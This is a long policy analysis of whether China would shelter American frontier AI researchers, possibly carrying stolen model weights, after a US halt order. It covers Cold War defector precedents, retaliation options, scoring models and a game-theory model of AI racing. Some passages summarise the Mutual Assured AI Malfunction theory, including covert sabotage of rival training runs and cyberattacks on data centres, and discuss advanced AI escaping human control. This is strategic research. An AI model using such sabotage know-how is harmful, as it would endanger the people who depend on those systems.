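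China's treatment of Nvidia is more informative because China had something to lose by being suspicious. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to get into or control a device) in the H20, an AI chip the company had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited recent proposals by American legislators that advanced chips for export should be able to report their location.

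Chinese officials warned AI companies against Nvidia's H20 chip on national security grounds, even though China badly needed it. As of August they had not banned it outright, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or spyware. Washington had banned H20 sales to China in April and relented only in July. Windows Central's *I'm worried about China* reports that Nvidia then wanted another 300,000 H20s from its manufacturer to meet Chinese demand, on top of 600,000 to 700,000 already in stock.

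Beijing was therefore willing to discourage the use of Nvidia technology that its own developers wanted. Its motives were probably mixed, because the warnings also helped Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei win customers. No Chinese industry would benefit in the same way from rumours about sixty researchers. Chinese companies have also given senior jobs to people from Google and OpenAI, apparently without much difficulty, but most of them were of Chinese origin and the authorities could check their backgrounds. Of the sixty, the ministry would probably clear the returning Chinese citizens first and the Americans last.

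### What suspicion cost the CIA

The CIA's treatment of Yuri Nosenko shows what can happen when a service distrusts a genuine defector. Nosenko, a KGB officer, defected to the United States in 1964. He said he had seen the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin, and that the KGB had not recruited Oswald. This was so convenient for Moscow that some CIA officers suspected the KGB had sent Nosenko to say it. An earlier defector had also warned them to expect false defectors.

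The CIA held Nosenko for more than three years without trial, much of the time in solitary confinement. It eventually decided that he was genuine and hired him as a consultant. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer with access to the whole file, wrote in a declassified article that Nosenko had identified or provided leads to some 238 Americans (cited in The Washington Times, 2007). But Tennent Bagley, the officer who had led his interrogation, remained convinced that Nosenko was a plant, according to The Cipher Brief's *BOOK REVIEW: The Spy Who Knew Too Much*.

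The dispute also damaged the CIA's other work. A later CIA study quotes an officer's April 1966 letter about the "morbid effect" of the case on collecting intelligence against the Soviet Union. In 1968 the agency's inspector general severely criticised the performance of the division responsible. An internal CIA review stresses that the agency did not act as a single body, and names the officers involved for that reason. In Beijing, too, the outcome might depend on which officials had better access to the leadership, those who wanted the technology or those who feared a trap.

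The CIA nearly lost one of its best sources because of the same fear. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar institute, tried several times in the late 1970s to volunteer, once by approaching the agency's station chief in person. *America's Soviet Sweetheart*, a review of a book about him, says headquarters repeatedly brushed him off as a likely dangle. According to the book, this was partly due to the influence of James Angleton, a former counterintelligence chief who had taught the agency to trust no one from the KGB. The CIA eventually accepted Tolkachev, and *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) calls the operation exceptional.

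Tolkachev could prove himself by handing over documents that the CIA's customers could check, and he stayed in Moscow, where he learned very little about the CIA. The sixty could also prove a good deal quickly, by improving a Chinese model or, in version B, by producing weights that worked. But unlike Tolkachev, they would then be working inside the programme the ministry was trying to protect.

### How Moscow used Western scientists

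Chinese officials would be receiving scientists rather than spies, so the closest precedents are Western scientists and engineers who went to the Soviet Union. One was Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had worked on the Canadian and British nuclear programmes. He disappeared with his family during a holiday in Europe in September 1950. No one has proved that he ever spied for Moscow.

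The Soviet government gave him a good salary, privileges and a post at the nuclear research centre in Dubna, north of Moscow, but kept him out of sight. He could not speak publicly until 1955 or visit Italy until 1978. He won a Stalin Prize in 1953 and did important work on neutrinos, very light particles that barely interact with matter. Isolation clearly didn't ruin him as a scientist. However, he could do particle physics without hurrying, whereas the sixty would fall behind in the race to build the next AI model if isolation slowed their work.

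The case of Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant suggests that a host does not always waste its defectors. They were American electrical engineers who spied for Moscow during the Second World War as part of Julius Rosenberg's spy ring. Usdin (2005), in *Tracking Julius Rosenberg's Lesser Known Associates*, says they copied more than 9,000 pages of secret documents about over 100 weapons programmes.

Barr and Sarant fled in 1950 as the FBI closed in on the ring. The KGB moved Barr from Paris to Prague and gave him a new identity as Joseph Berg, the son of immigrants to South Africa. Even there, its officers met him in secret and didn't tell the Czech authorities who he was. His wife, whom he met in Czechoslovakia, learned that he was American only after 20 years of marriage. Sarant escaped through Mexico, where Polish intelligence officers hid him for six months. He spent another six months in a luxury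 flat in Warsaw before joining Barr in Moscow. Six weeks later the KGB sent both men to Prague.

In Prague they led 30 engineers at a military research institute, although Czech security officials thought they were foreign spies. Basic electronic parts were so scarce that the team had to make its own, but it still built a working prototype of a computer that used radar to aim anti-aircraft guns. A senior Soviet aviation official was impressed and brought them to Leningrad in January 1956, where they ran a secret laboratory and could recruit anyone they wanted. Their first project there helped to track the Sputnik satellite, and in 1958 they received one of the Soviet Union's highest medals.

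They went on to design microelectronics, mainly for the military, and their team built the first digital computer for Soviet submarines. Sarant also helped persuade the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to build a new centre for microelectronics at Zelenograd, outside Moscow. He expected to run it but became only its deputy head. After Khrushchev fell from power in 1964, Sarant's rivals in the electronics ministry forced him out of Zelenograd, and in the 1970s he moved to Vladivostok, on the Pacific coast. Nobody had shown that either man was disloyal, but their position had depended on Khrushchev's support.

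### How China would probably handle the sixty

These cases suggest that hosts tend to admit newcomers, isolate them, disperse them and use their skills slowly. Pontecorvo was admitted and isolated. The evidence for dispersal comes mostly from the German nuclear scientists who went to the Soviet Union after 1945, whom Moscow divided among several institutes. Even a scientist the host had trusted for almost twenty years could defect. Heinz Barwich, one of these Germans, won a Stalin Prize and later ran East Germany's main nuclear research centre before defecting to the West in 1964.

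Barr and Sarant fit the pattern only in part. Moscow hid them and was slow to bring them into its own laboratories, but it kept them together and then gave them more responsibility than most Soviet engineers ever had. This was easier because they had already risked their lives for the Soviet Union and handed over thousands of genuine documents, so the KGB knew far more about them than the Chinese ministry would know about the sixty. There were also only two of them. If Beijing followed this example, it would most likely give real authority to a few newcomers who had proved useful and keep the others under closer watch.

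The main difference from the Soviet cases is how quickly the newcomers' knowledge would lose its value. More than five years passed between Sarant's flight and the Leningrad laboratory, and expertise in radar and computing was still valuable by then. A seven-month lead in AI would disappear long before five years had passed. The ministry would probably have to either limit itself to a few weeks of interviews and then supervise the newcomers' work, or accept that their knowledge would go out of date while it investigated them.

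Splitting the group into six teams of ten would not change the chance that it contained an agent, but it would limit what any one agent could see. It would also break up people who were used to working together. Taking only ten people instead of sixty would cut the chance of an agent from 26% to 5%, assuming the same 0.5% chance for each person. This makes a small team more attractive to the security services than its share of the technical knowledge would suggest.

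Isolating the newcomers would reduce China's gain far more in version A than in version B. If the ministry let Chinese engineers question the newcomers but kept the newcomers out of the research, the long-term speed-up would disappear, and the interviews might pass on only 30% of the lead instead of half. The gain in version A would then be 0.3 × (7 − 4), or 0.9 months. In version B, Chinese engineers could run the weights on computers with no outside connection while the newcomers stayed in another building. If the engineers got the model working within a month, China would still gain about 5.4 months.

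China would probably not turn the whole group away over counterintelligence concerns, since it could learn something from them under guard before deciding what to do next. But those concerns make it very unlikely that China would allow an independent foreign lab with its own staff and computers. They would also make the first few months unpleasant for the newcomers, who would already need permission to travel and might spend their days being questioned about old emails. Some would put up with that if they expected to return to research soon. Others might stop cooperating, and the ministry could easily take that as confirmation of its suspicions.

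## What retaliation the host would risk

If China kept the sixty, Washington could respond with anything from a diplomatic protest to a military strike. No government has punished another for sheltering an AI lab, so the best evidence is how the United States has punished China over other matters and how China has retaliated.

### The steps Washington could take

Washington would probably begin by demanding the lab's staff back, which requires no special law. It can also expel the host's diplomats, since the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations lets a country do so without giving a reason. In July 2020 the United States closed China's consulate in Houston, which it accused of spying, and China closed the American consulate in Chengdu within days. Beijing could cut off communication too, as it did in August 2022 when it suspended a hotline with Washington after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker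 of the House, visited Taiwan. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, the two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore the hotline but have made little use of it.

Tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment are a likely next step. The Commerce Department could impose them under its existing export control powers, as it has done repeatedly since it blacklisted Huawei in 2019. Much of what Washington could restrict is therefore already restricted, with the important exception of foreign-made equipment. UA.News' *US and EU to resume talks on China* mentions a bill in Congress that could make companies such as ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of the most advanced chip-printing machines, stop supplying and servicing equipment in China. Washington has also just proposed new tariffs on European goods, which won't make European governments more willing to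 help.

China's best reply is to withhold minerals. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment. China produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Beijing suspended the ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. However, China still bans exports to the American military of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

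Rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and missiles, have given China even more leverage. In the autumn of 2025 Washington extended its technology export controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and Beijing soon announced sweeping controls on rare earths. By the end of October both governments had agreed to suspend these measures for a year, as Euro2day (2025) reported. Beijing would probably expect the same threat to work again.

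The President could also use IEEPA, the emergency powers law, to freeze the American assets of the people and institutes involved. The United States did this in 2020 to Chen Quanguo, a member of China's Politburo, over abuses in Xinjiang. A more specific law, in force since January 2023, might apply to the stolen weights in version B. It requires the President to sanction foreigners who knowingly benefit from serious thefts of American trade secrets that threaten national security, though he can waive the sanctions.

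China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets it retaliate by freezing assets. On 30 November 2026 American officials warned that, under newer Chinese regulations, companies could have their assets seized for obeying American sanctions or export controls, according to Sky News Arabia (2026). China's Commerce Ministry replied that its rules are purely defensive and that law-abiding companies have nothing to fear (HK01, 2026). American companies with factories in China could still be unable to obey both governments.

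Secondary sanctions, which punish third parties for dealing with a sanctioned person or firm, would hurt more. They rest on IEEPA and on statutes about particular countries. The United States cut the Bank of Kunlun off from its financial system in 2012 for dealing with Iranian banks, and in 2018 it sanctioned China's military procurement agency and its director, Li Shangfu, for buying Russian weapons. After Li became defence minister, China refused to let him meet his American counterpart while the sanctions remained. But the United States has apparently never imposed secondary sanctions on one of China's biggest banks, because the damage would spread through the world economy.

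Cyber sabotage would be a bigger step. The President can order covert action by intelligence agencies, and Congress has confirmed that the armed forces may carry out clandestine cyber operations. China has often accused the United States of hacking for intelligence, but no destructive American cyberattack on China has become public. China could reply in kind. In 2024, American agencies said Chinese state hackers had broken into energy, water and transport systems so they could disrupt them in a crisis.

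The last step is military force, which the UN Charter allows only in self-defence or with the approval of the Security Council, where China has a veto. The United States has not deliberately attacked Chinese territory since China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, and it would not do so to punish China for sheltering sixty engineers.

### How much retaliation would cancel the gain

Limits on chips and equipment could cancel the technical benefit most directly, because they would slow the same Chinese developers that the lab helped. The computing power used for leading models grows about 4.5-fold a year. If Chinese computing power grows at that rate, losing a fraction f of it sets developers back by ln(1/(1 − f)) ÷ ln 4.5 years. A 29% loss would cancel the 2.7-month gain in version A, and a loss of about 56% would cancel the 6.6-month gain in version B.

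The formula assumes that progress depends only on computing power, so it probably overstates the damage. But if Chinese capacity grows more slowly than 4.5-fold a year, smaller losses would be enough.

The loss from stopping licensed chip sales would be far smaller than either figure. The best chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's H200, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on a "paucity of orders" for it. Beijing might care more about future sales. Trump has suggested that the United States could sell China Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A ban on servicing chipmaking equipment might eventually reduce China's computing power by 29%, but Beijing might discount that loss because it would build up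 over years.

### Whether the project would be a target for sabotage

The best-known theory of sabotage between AI powers is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which is modeled on nuclear deterrence. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if a state tries to build AI powerful enough to dominate all others, its rivals have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If the state loses control of the AI, its rivals are in danger, and if it keeps control, it can use the AI against them. Since AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, a state that understands this should not try. According to the paper, AI superpowers are already in this situation, without any treaty.

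The methods they list begin with spying, followed by covert sabotage, such as making a training run produce a worse model or chips fail more often. A rival could then move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then physical attacks on them, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

The theory concerns bids for dominance, especially through automated AI research that rapidly improves itself, so it mostly doesn't cover a sheltered lab. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare data centres that only run consumer services. In version A, China would gain only 2.7 months, which hardly amounts to a bid for dominance.

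A unilateral halt would change this after a few months. Chinese developers would pass the best American model with or without the newcomers, and Washington might then see China's whole AI programme as a threat. The lab would make that happen sooner, particularly in version B. Hendrycks and colleagues also list the theft of weights as a form of covert sabotage. If Washington believed Beijing had arranged the theft in version B, it could claim China had attacked first.

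Critics of MAIM, including analysts at the RAND Corporation, doubt that a state could detect a dangerous project in time, stop one that its owner had dispersed, or avoid a wider conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated many of these objections. On detection, they argue that most AI companies are easy to spy on and that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Spying would be harder if the relocated staff worked under guard on isolated computers, although Washington might have an agent among them.

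The paper's answer on dispersal is less complete because it mainly concerns fortified sites, not a project spread over many ordinary ones. Building a data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and the site would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. Sabotage would be even less useful against a defecting lab, because it can't remove what the lab's staff have already taught their hosts, and China could keep copies of the weights in several places.

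To limit escalation, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that rivals make clear in advance which attacks they might use and in what order. It also recommends that states improve their cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, and build data centres far from cities. It notes that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many attacks. But an attack that the host doesn't notice won't deter it. If a Chinese training run kept failing and the Ministry of State Security suspected sabotage but couldn't confirm it, it would probably blame the Western lab's staff first.

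### Protective actions under the draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty would give sabotage a legal basis. Article XII would let any party take "protective actions" when it has credible evidence that someone is trying, or is about to try, to build artificial superintelligence in breach of the treaty. These actions could include cyber operations, chip seizures and military attacks on AI hardware. They would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, a party would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

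The article also sets limits meant to stop a strike from becoming a war. A state that acts must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the danger as an excuse to seize territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the treaty's executive council reviews each action afterwards.

No such treaty provision would apply in the running case, because the halt is unilateral. If China had joined such a treaty, it would have agreed not to treat a measured American response as aggression if it later sheltered a lab working towards superintelligence. The draft is also meant to cover states that haven't joined, but a treaty can't take away the rights of a country that never signed it. For an outsider like China, the article would mainly be a warning that the parties would not object to an attack.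 The draft bases pre-emptive action on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. Many governments reject pre-emptive self-defence altogether, and even its supporters usually require an imminent attack.

### What international law says about sheltering

A halt order has no legal force in China, and international law does not generally require a country to return fugitives without a treaty. Washington would need to argue that China was letting people endanger others from its territory.

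The leading case is *Corfu Channel*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1949. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The court held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. It also said that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate another country's rights. In the earlier *Trail Smelter* arbitration, Canada had to pay for damage that a Canadian smelter's fumes had done to American farmland. Washington could cite both cases if a dangerous AI escaped from a Chinese data centre.

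They would be much harder to cite before anything had gone wrong. States do have some duty to prevent serious harm across borders, but the British ships had already hit mines, while the danger from an AI model would be a forecast that experts dispute. Chinese developers would be doing the same work lawfully, as American labs would have been until the day of the halt.

The law on terrorism goes further. In 2001 Security Council Resolution 1373 required every state to deny terrorists a safe haven, and many governments accepted the American attack on Afghanistan, whose rulers were sheltering al-Qaeda, as self-defence. But that attack followed the murder of almost 3,000 people, so sheltering sixty engineers who are training a model is not a comparable case.

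Washington could use the milder steps without proving any of this, because it has no general duty to sell China chips or issue visas to Chinese officials. To suspend its own obligations, it would need proof that China had broken international law, and its response would still have to be proportionate and avoid force. A breach would be much easier to prove under a joint halt, since sheltering a lab could break China's own promise. Quiet absorption into state institutes would strengthen the American case if it were discovered, because a state is responsible for its own institutes but not automatically for what a private company does.

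### What Beijing would put at stake

By December 2026, China had more to lose from a quarrel with Washington than a year earlier. During Xi's state visit in September, the two governments agreed to extend their trade truce by two months and keep working on lower tariffs for about $30 billion of goods, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents.

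A dispute about a defecting lab could easily spread to tariffs, since the same officials handle trade and AI. China's Commerce Ministry said in September that the AI dialogue began as part of the trade talks (Yicai, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first session, and United Daily News (2026) reported that the second was due on 27 November. In Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent says he expects the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release.

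The two governments might be able to discuss the lab through the incident channel. But the White House has not defined an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). If Washington asked about the sixty, Beijing could reply that a few researchers changing jobs is not an incident.

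Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and plan to meet in Miami in mid-December. Their governments sometimes describe their agreements differently. The White House said in September that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government's text announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

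The differences between the American and Chinese accounts of Shenzhen are more important. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and moderate regulation. The Chinese account, quoted by Rediff (2026), says only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA notes that no written statement included the military agreement. If a lab reached China, American officials might accuse Beijing of breaking an understanding it had never acknowledged in writing.

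Beijing's behaviour in November suggests it values the truce. Its Commerce Ministry said the new American rule on foreign data centres violated understandings between the leaders and threatened countermeasures, but a week later it extended the suspension of the minerals ban instead. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) explains that Xi wants stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027. Analysts quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) think he has gained more than Trump from their three summits this year, so by sheltering a lab he would risk an arrangement that suits him.

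Military contacts are improving too, though the two sides have not yet finished a promised memorandum on preventing crises. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, says the United States seeks "strategic stability" (*US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, The Korea Times, 2026).

These good relations may not last until a halt order arrives. Trump opposes a halt, so a later president is more likely to order one. Many Chinese foreign policy experts expect hostility to return once Trump leaves office, according to Minval Politika's summary of an article in the American magazine *Foreign Affairs*, and Beijing wants to secure what it can before then. If they are right, China would by then have less to lose by sheltering a lab.

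### Whether Beijing would believe a threat

A threat of retaliation from the present administration would be unconvincing. In September, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", so he would be threatening China for doing what he wants American companies to do. A threat from a government that had ordered a halt would be more convincing, because stopping one of its most valuable industries would be strong evidence that it believed its own warnings.

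Washington's willingness to retaliate would also depend on why it ordered the halt. Sixty people working in China would do Americans little harm if the aim was to protect jobs. But if Washington feared that an advanced AI might escape human control and kill people anywhere, moving the work to China would not make Americans any safer. Washington would then have a selfish reason to carry out its threats, and frightened allies might help.

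This makes threats over the lab only somewhat more believable, because a unilateral halt leaves China's own developers at work. If the government that ordered the halt tolerated the work of thousands of Chinese researchers, it could not convincingly call sixty more intolerable. It would want China to join the halt, and severe sanctions could end any talks about joining. Beijing would also remember that its controls on minerals helped make Washington back down in 2025.

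The likeliest result is limited punishment while the two governments keep talking. The following estimates are guesses about what Washington would do within a year of discovering the lab, under a unilateral halt:

| American response | People only, quietly absorbed | Open hosting, or stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Expulsions, visa bans or cancelled talks | 80% | 95% |
| Asset freezes on those involved | 60% | 85% |
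| New limits on chips or equipment | 40% | 70% |
| Cyber sabotage of the project | 10% | 30% |
| Secondary sanctions on a major Chinese bank | 3% | 10% |
| Military force | well below 1% | well below 1% |

Asset freezes rank above chip limits because Washington can aim them at a few people and institutes without hurting American companies. The percentages are higher for open hosting because a public challenge is harder for an American president to ignore. They are also higher for stolen weights because the theft would give Washington a legal case and a strong technical reason to act. A halt that followed a deadly AI accident would raise most of these percentages.

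## Combining the estimates into a judgement

Beijing can host the lab openly, absorb it quietly, refuse it or trade its people back. A simple score puts the four options on one scale:

score = value of the capability gained + political gain − security cost − (probability of retaliation × cost of retaliation)

This section measures the host's gains and losses in points, an arbitrary unit. A month of AI progress is worth 10 points to the host, so a loss of 60 points is as bad as losing six months of progress. Nobody has measured how Beijing weighs chips against propaganda, so all the inputs below are illustrative. An analyst who disagrees with one can change it and see whether the answer changes.

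### Scoring the running case

Suppose open hosting brings a political gain of 5 points and a security loss of 8, with a 70% chance of retaliation that would subtract 60 points. The expected loss from retaliation is then 42 points. Version A (people only) saves China 2.7 months and scores 27 + 5 − 8 − 42 = −18. Version B (people and weights) saves 6.6 months and scores 66 + 5 − 8 − 42 = 21.

Quiet absorption keeps only 60% of the capability gain, because researchers get less done when they are guarded and separated from each other. It brings no political gain and loses 6 points on security. The chance of retaliation falls to 25%, which subtracts an expected 15 points. Version A scores 16.2 − 6 − 15 = −4.8 and version B scores 39.6 − 6 − 15 = 18.6. Refusal scores 0, and trading the people back scores 8, the value of a modest concession from Washington.

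| Option | Version A (people only) | Version B (people and weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Open hosting | −18 | 21 |
| Quiet absorption | −4.8 | 18.6 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Trading the people back | 8 | 8 |

In version A, trading scores highest, and refusal also beats both kinds of shelter. In version B, both kinds of shelter beat trading. Open hosting beats refusal once the gain exceeds 4.5 months, and quiet absorption does so once the gain exceeds 3.5 months. To beat a trade worth 8 points, the gain must be 5.3 months for open hosting and 4.8 months for quiet absorption.

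The narrow win for open hosting in version B is the least believable of these results. It disappears if the chance of retaliation is 75% instead of 70%, or if the political gain is zero. The gain could easily be zero or negative, since hosting a stolen model would contradict Beijing's denials.

The 60% figure also leaves out a difference between the versions. If security officers kept the newcomers out of the research, China would keep only about a third of the gain in version A but four-fifths in version B, where most of the gain comes from the weights. Quiet absorption would then score −12 in version A and 33 in version B. However, Washington would be more likely to punish the theft of weights. If the chance of retaliation in version B rises from 25% to 44%, in line with the earlier estimates for stolen weights, the score there falls to about 22. Quiet absorption is therefore probably Beijing's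 best option in version B, though not by much.

Beijing could also question the people first and trade them later. In version A, a few months of interviews might yield 0.9 months of progress, or 9 points. If the people were still worth 4 points in a trade afterwards, the total would be 13. That would beat an immediate trade as long as the security burden and the risk of retaliation together came to less than 5 points.

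### Which inputs decide the result

The table below changes one input at a time and shows the best option, with its score in brackets.

| Change | Best option in version A | Best option in version B |
|---|---|---|
| None | Trade (8) | Open hosting (21) |
| A month of progress is worth 5 points | Trade (8) | Trade (8) |
| A month of progress is worth 20 points | Quiet absorption (11.4) | Open hosting (87) |
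| Retaliation costs 30 points | Trade (8) | Open hosting (42) |
| Retaliation costs 120 points | Trade (8) | Trade (8) |
| Both security costs double | Trade (8) | Open hosting (13) |
| Open hosting brings no political gain | Trade (8) | Quiet absorption (18.6) |
| The lead is 3 months | Trade (8) | Trade (8) |
| The lead is 12 months | Quiet absorption (10.2) | Open hosting (66) |
| The lab arrives three months into the halt | Trade (8) | Trade (8) |

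The judgement depends most on whether the weights arrive, then on the size of the lead and the value Beijing puts on a month of progress. In version B, some form of shelter beats trading if the lead is more than about five months. In version A, the lead would have to be more than eleven months, which is longer than any measured recently. Security costs and propaganda mostly affect the form shelter takes.

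Retaliation matters in version B only if it does China severe damage. Sixty points is already a lot. To do that much damage through chips alone, Washington would have to remove about half of China's AI computing power, so the figure makes more sense if it also includes lost trade and the end of the truce. If Beijing expected only a few visa bans and asset freezes, doing perhaps 20 points of damage, open hosting would narrowly beat trading even in version A, by 10 points to 8.

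### What a joint halt would change

If China had also promised to stop, open hosting would harm it politically, say by 15 points, and the chance of retaliation might rise to 90%. Hosting would then be better than refusing only if the gain exceeded 7.7 months. The gain in Version B is smaller than that, so it scores −11.

Quiet absorption is harder to rule out. A secret breach has no political consequences until someone discovers it, so version B still scores 18.6 with the original inputs. Trading becomes the better option only when the chance of retaliation passes about 43%, which would probably require inspectors. A month of progress might also be worth more when everyone else has stopped. If it were worth 15 points, the chance of retaliation would have to pass 76% for trading to be the better option.

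China seems unlikely to sign such an agreement soon. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 5% chance that, before 2030, the US and China would sign a treaty to limit artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people. *MAD problem*, a magazine article, cites Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, who says Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically stronger country. The "unequal treaties" of the 19th century have made officials wary of anything that might fix China in second place. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion piece in the Brussels Times, adds that China is building power plants much faster than America, so a slowdown now would limit China just as this advantage began to matter.

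### When fear of AI would make a host refuse

The score has no term for the danger of AI itself. A government that expected advanced AI to escape human control might turn away even a lab that scored well. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when that fear would lead a state to stop developing superintelligence out of self-interest alone.

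Their game has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each decides once whether to race or pause. A state that wins by racing keeps control of its AI with probability s, which they set at 0.85 after looking at surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses and still wins always keeps control. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − W, where W runs from 0 (winning brings no advantage) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If the winner loses control, both states suffer harm C, which can be much greater than 1.

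If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Here Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Racing against a paused rival brings a boost of B = (1 − s) ÷ σ. When the frontrunner pauses, the laggard prefers to pause too if

C ≥ W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × P − 1

The frontrunner goes on pausing while the laggard races if

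C ≥ sW ÷ (1 − s) × (eᴮ − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

These thresholds, and the matching ones for each state's other choice, produce four possible situations. In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust both would rather pause together than race, but each will race if it expects the other to. In Subversion the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it, which is close to the case of an American halt that China ignored.

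In a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1) and a lead of Δ = 0.2, the formulas give Subversion for any C between about 1.4 and 3.6. China would keep racing unless it thought that losing control of AI was at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win was good. Doubling the uncertainty lowers that threshold to about 1.6, because a sprint is less tempting when it might not work.

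Sheltering a lab would narrow the lead. Suppose C is 3 and the newcomers help cut Δ from 0.2 to 0.1. The frontrunner would then continue its halt against a racing rival only if C were at least 4.3, so it would start racing again. The situation would change from Subversion to Trust, and the host would lose the one-sided halt it was benefiting from. This holds even if American voters aren't angered by the sight of defectors in Beijing, and even if the host isn't afraid of AI.

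A host that feared losing control would be even less welcoming. In version B of the running case, trading becomes the best option once worries about control reduce the value of a month from 10 points to about 7. A host can reach that point well before it is frightened enough to stop its own developers.

The game is a rough guide at best. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states consider losing control equally bad, that each acts as a single decision-maker, and that the race ends when one of them wins. A state that "pauses" in their model can still build superintelligence, only more carefully, while a halt order would stop the work. A real halt would therefore give the trailing state a bigger opportunity than the formulas suggest. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

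It also argues that governments increasingly fear losing control, which would make a moratorium more likely. But its evidence is mostly American polls, open letters, a Biden executive order that Trump has since revoked, and summits and safety institutes set up largely by Western countries. None of it measures how the Chinese leadership sees the risk.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, thinks Chinese leaders do not regard AI as an existential threat. Chinese companies are short of computing power, so AI that improves itself beyond human control seems far off to these leaders. He says Beijing worries more about AI helping to start a mass movement against the Communist Party. The Chinese safety framework that warns of self-improving AI is evidence against this view, but officials can publish a warning without giving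 it much weight. Chan's explanation also suggests that Chinese leaders could come to fear losing control of AI more if a lab arrived with a model that already did much of its own research.

### Published forecasts and exercises

No published forecast or exercise appears to cover a lab moving to China after a halt order. The nearest forecast is a small play-money market, Manifold's *Will OpenAI, Google Deepmind or Anthropic de-domicile from the UK/US before 2027?*, which gave a 7% chance in the spring. Only an official move of a company's headquarters counts, whatever the destination, so sixty people quietly joining a Chinese institute would not.

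The forecast on a related Metaculus question, *Will US government forbid an AI training run outside the US*, was a 17.5% chance that Washington will forbid a training run abroad on national security grounds by 2038. Only two people had forecast, so the estimate is close to worthless.

The exercises test crises other than a lab defecting to a rival power. RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series called Day After AGI in which participants play the president's senior security advisers. In the session that *Infinite Potential* describes, they respond to a crash AI programme in China, and then to an American company that believes it has built AGI and asks the government for support. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an exercise about a possible loss of control at a frontier lab, with signs of foreign interference and a possible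 Chinese breakthrough. Either organisation could add a defecting lab to its scenario without much trouble.

The closest published analysis is Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, written in March 2026 after the Pentagon moved to blacklist Anthropic as a supplier. He concludes that American allies couldn't attract the company. Anthropic alone had about a million Amazon chips coming online at one site, while Europe's entire public stock was about 57,000. The company would also lose access to American investors, and he expects Washington would cut off its computing power in the United States if it tried to leave.

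Leicht also warns that a public offer would force the company to prove its loyalty by refusing publicly. A host that really wanted a lab would therefore say very little.

### A rough forecast

An analyst has to convert the scores into probabilities before using them, which takes some judgement. The table below gives the chance of each outcome for most of the sixty, one year after they arrive, assuming a unilateral halt and relations much as they are now.

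| Outcome after a year | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Open hosting | 2% | 5% |
| Quiet absorption | 30% | 65% |
| Refusal | 43% | 10% |
| Handed back or traded | 25% | 20% |

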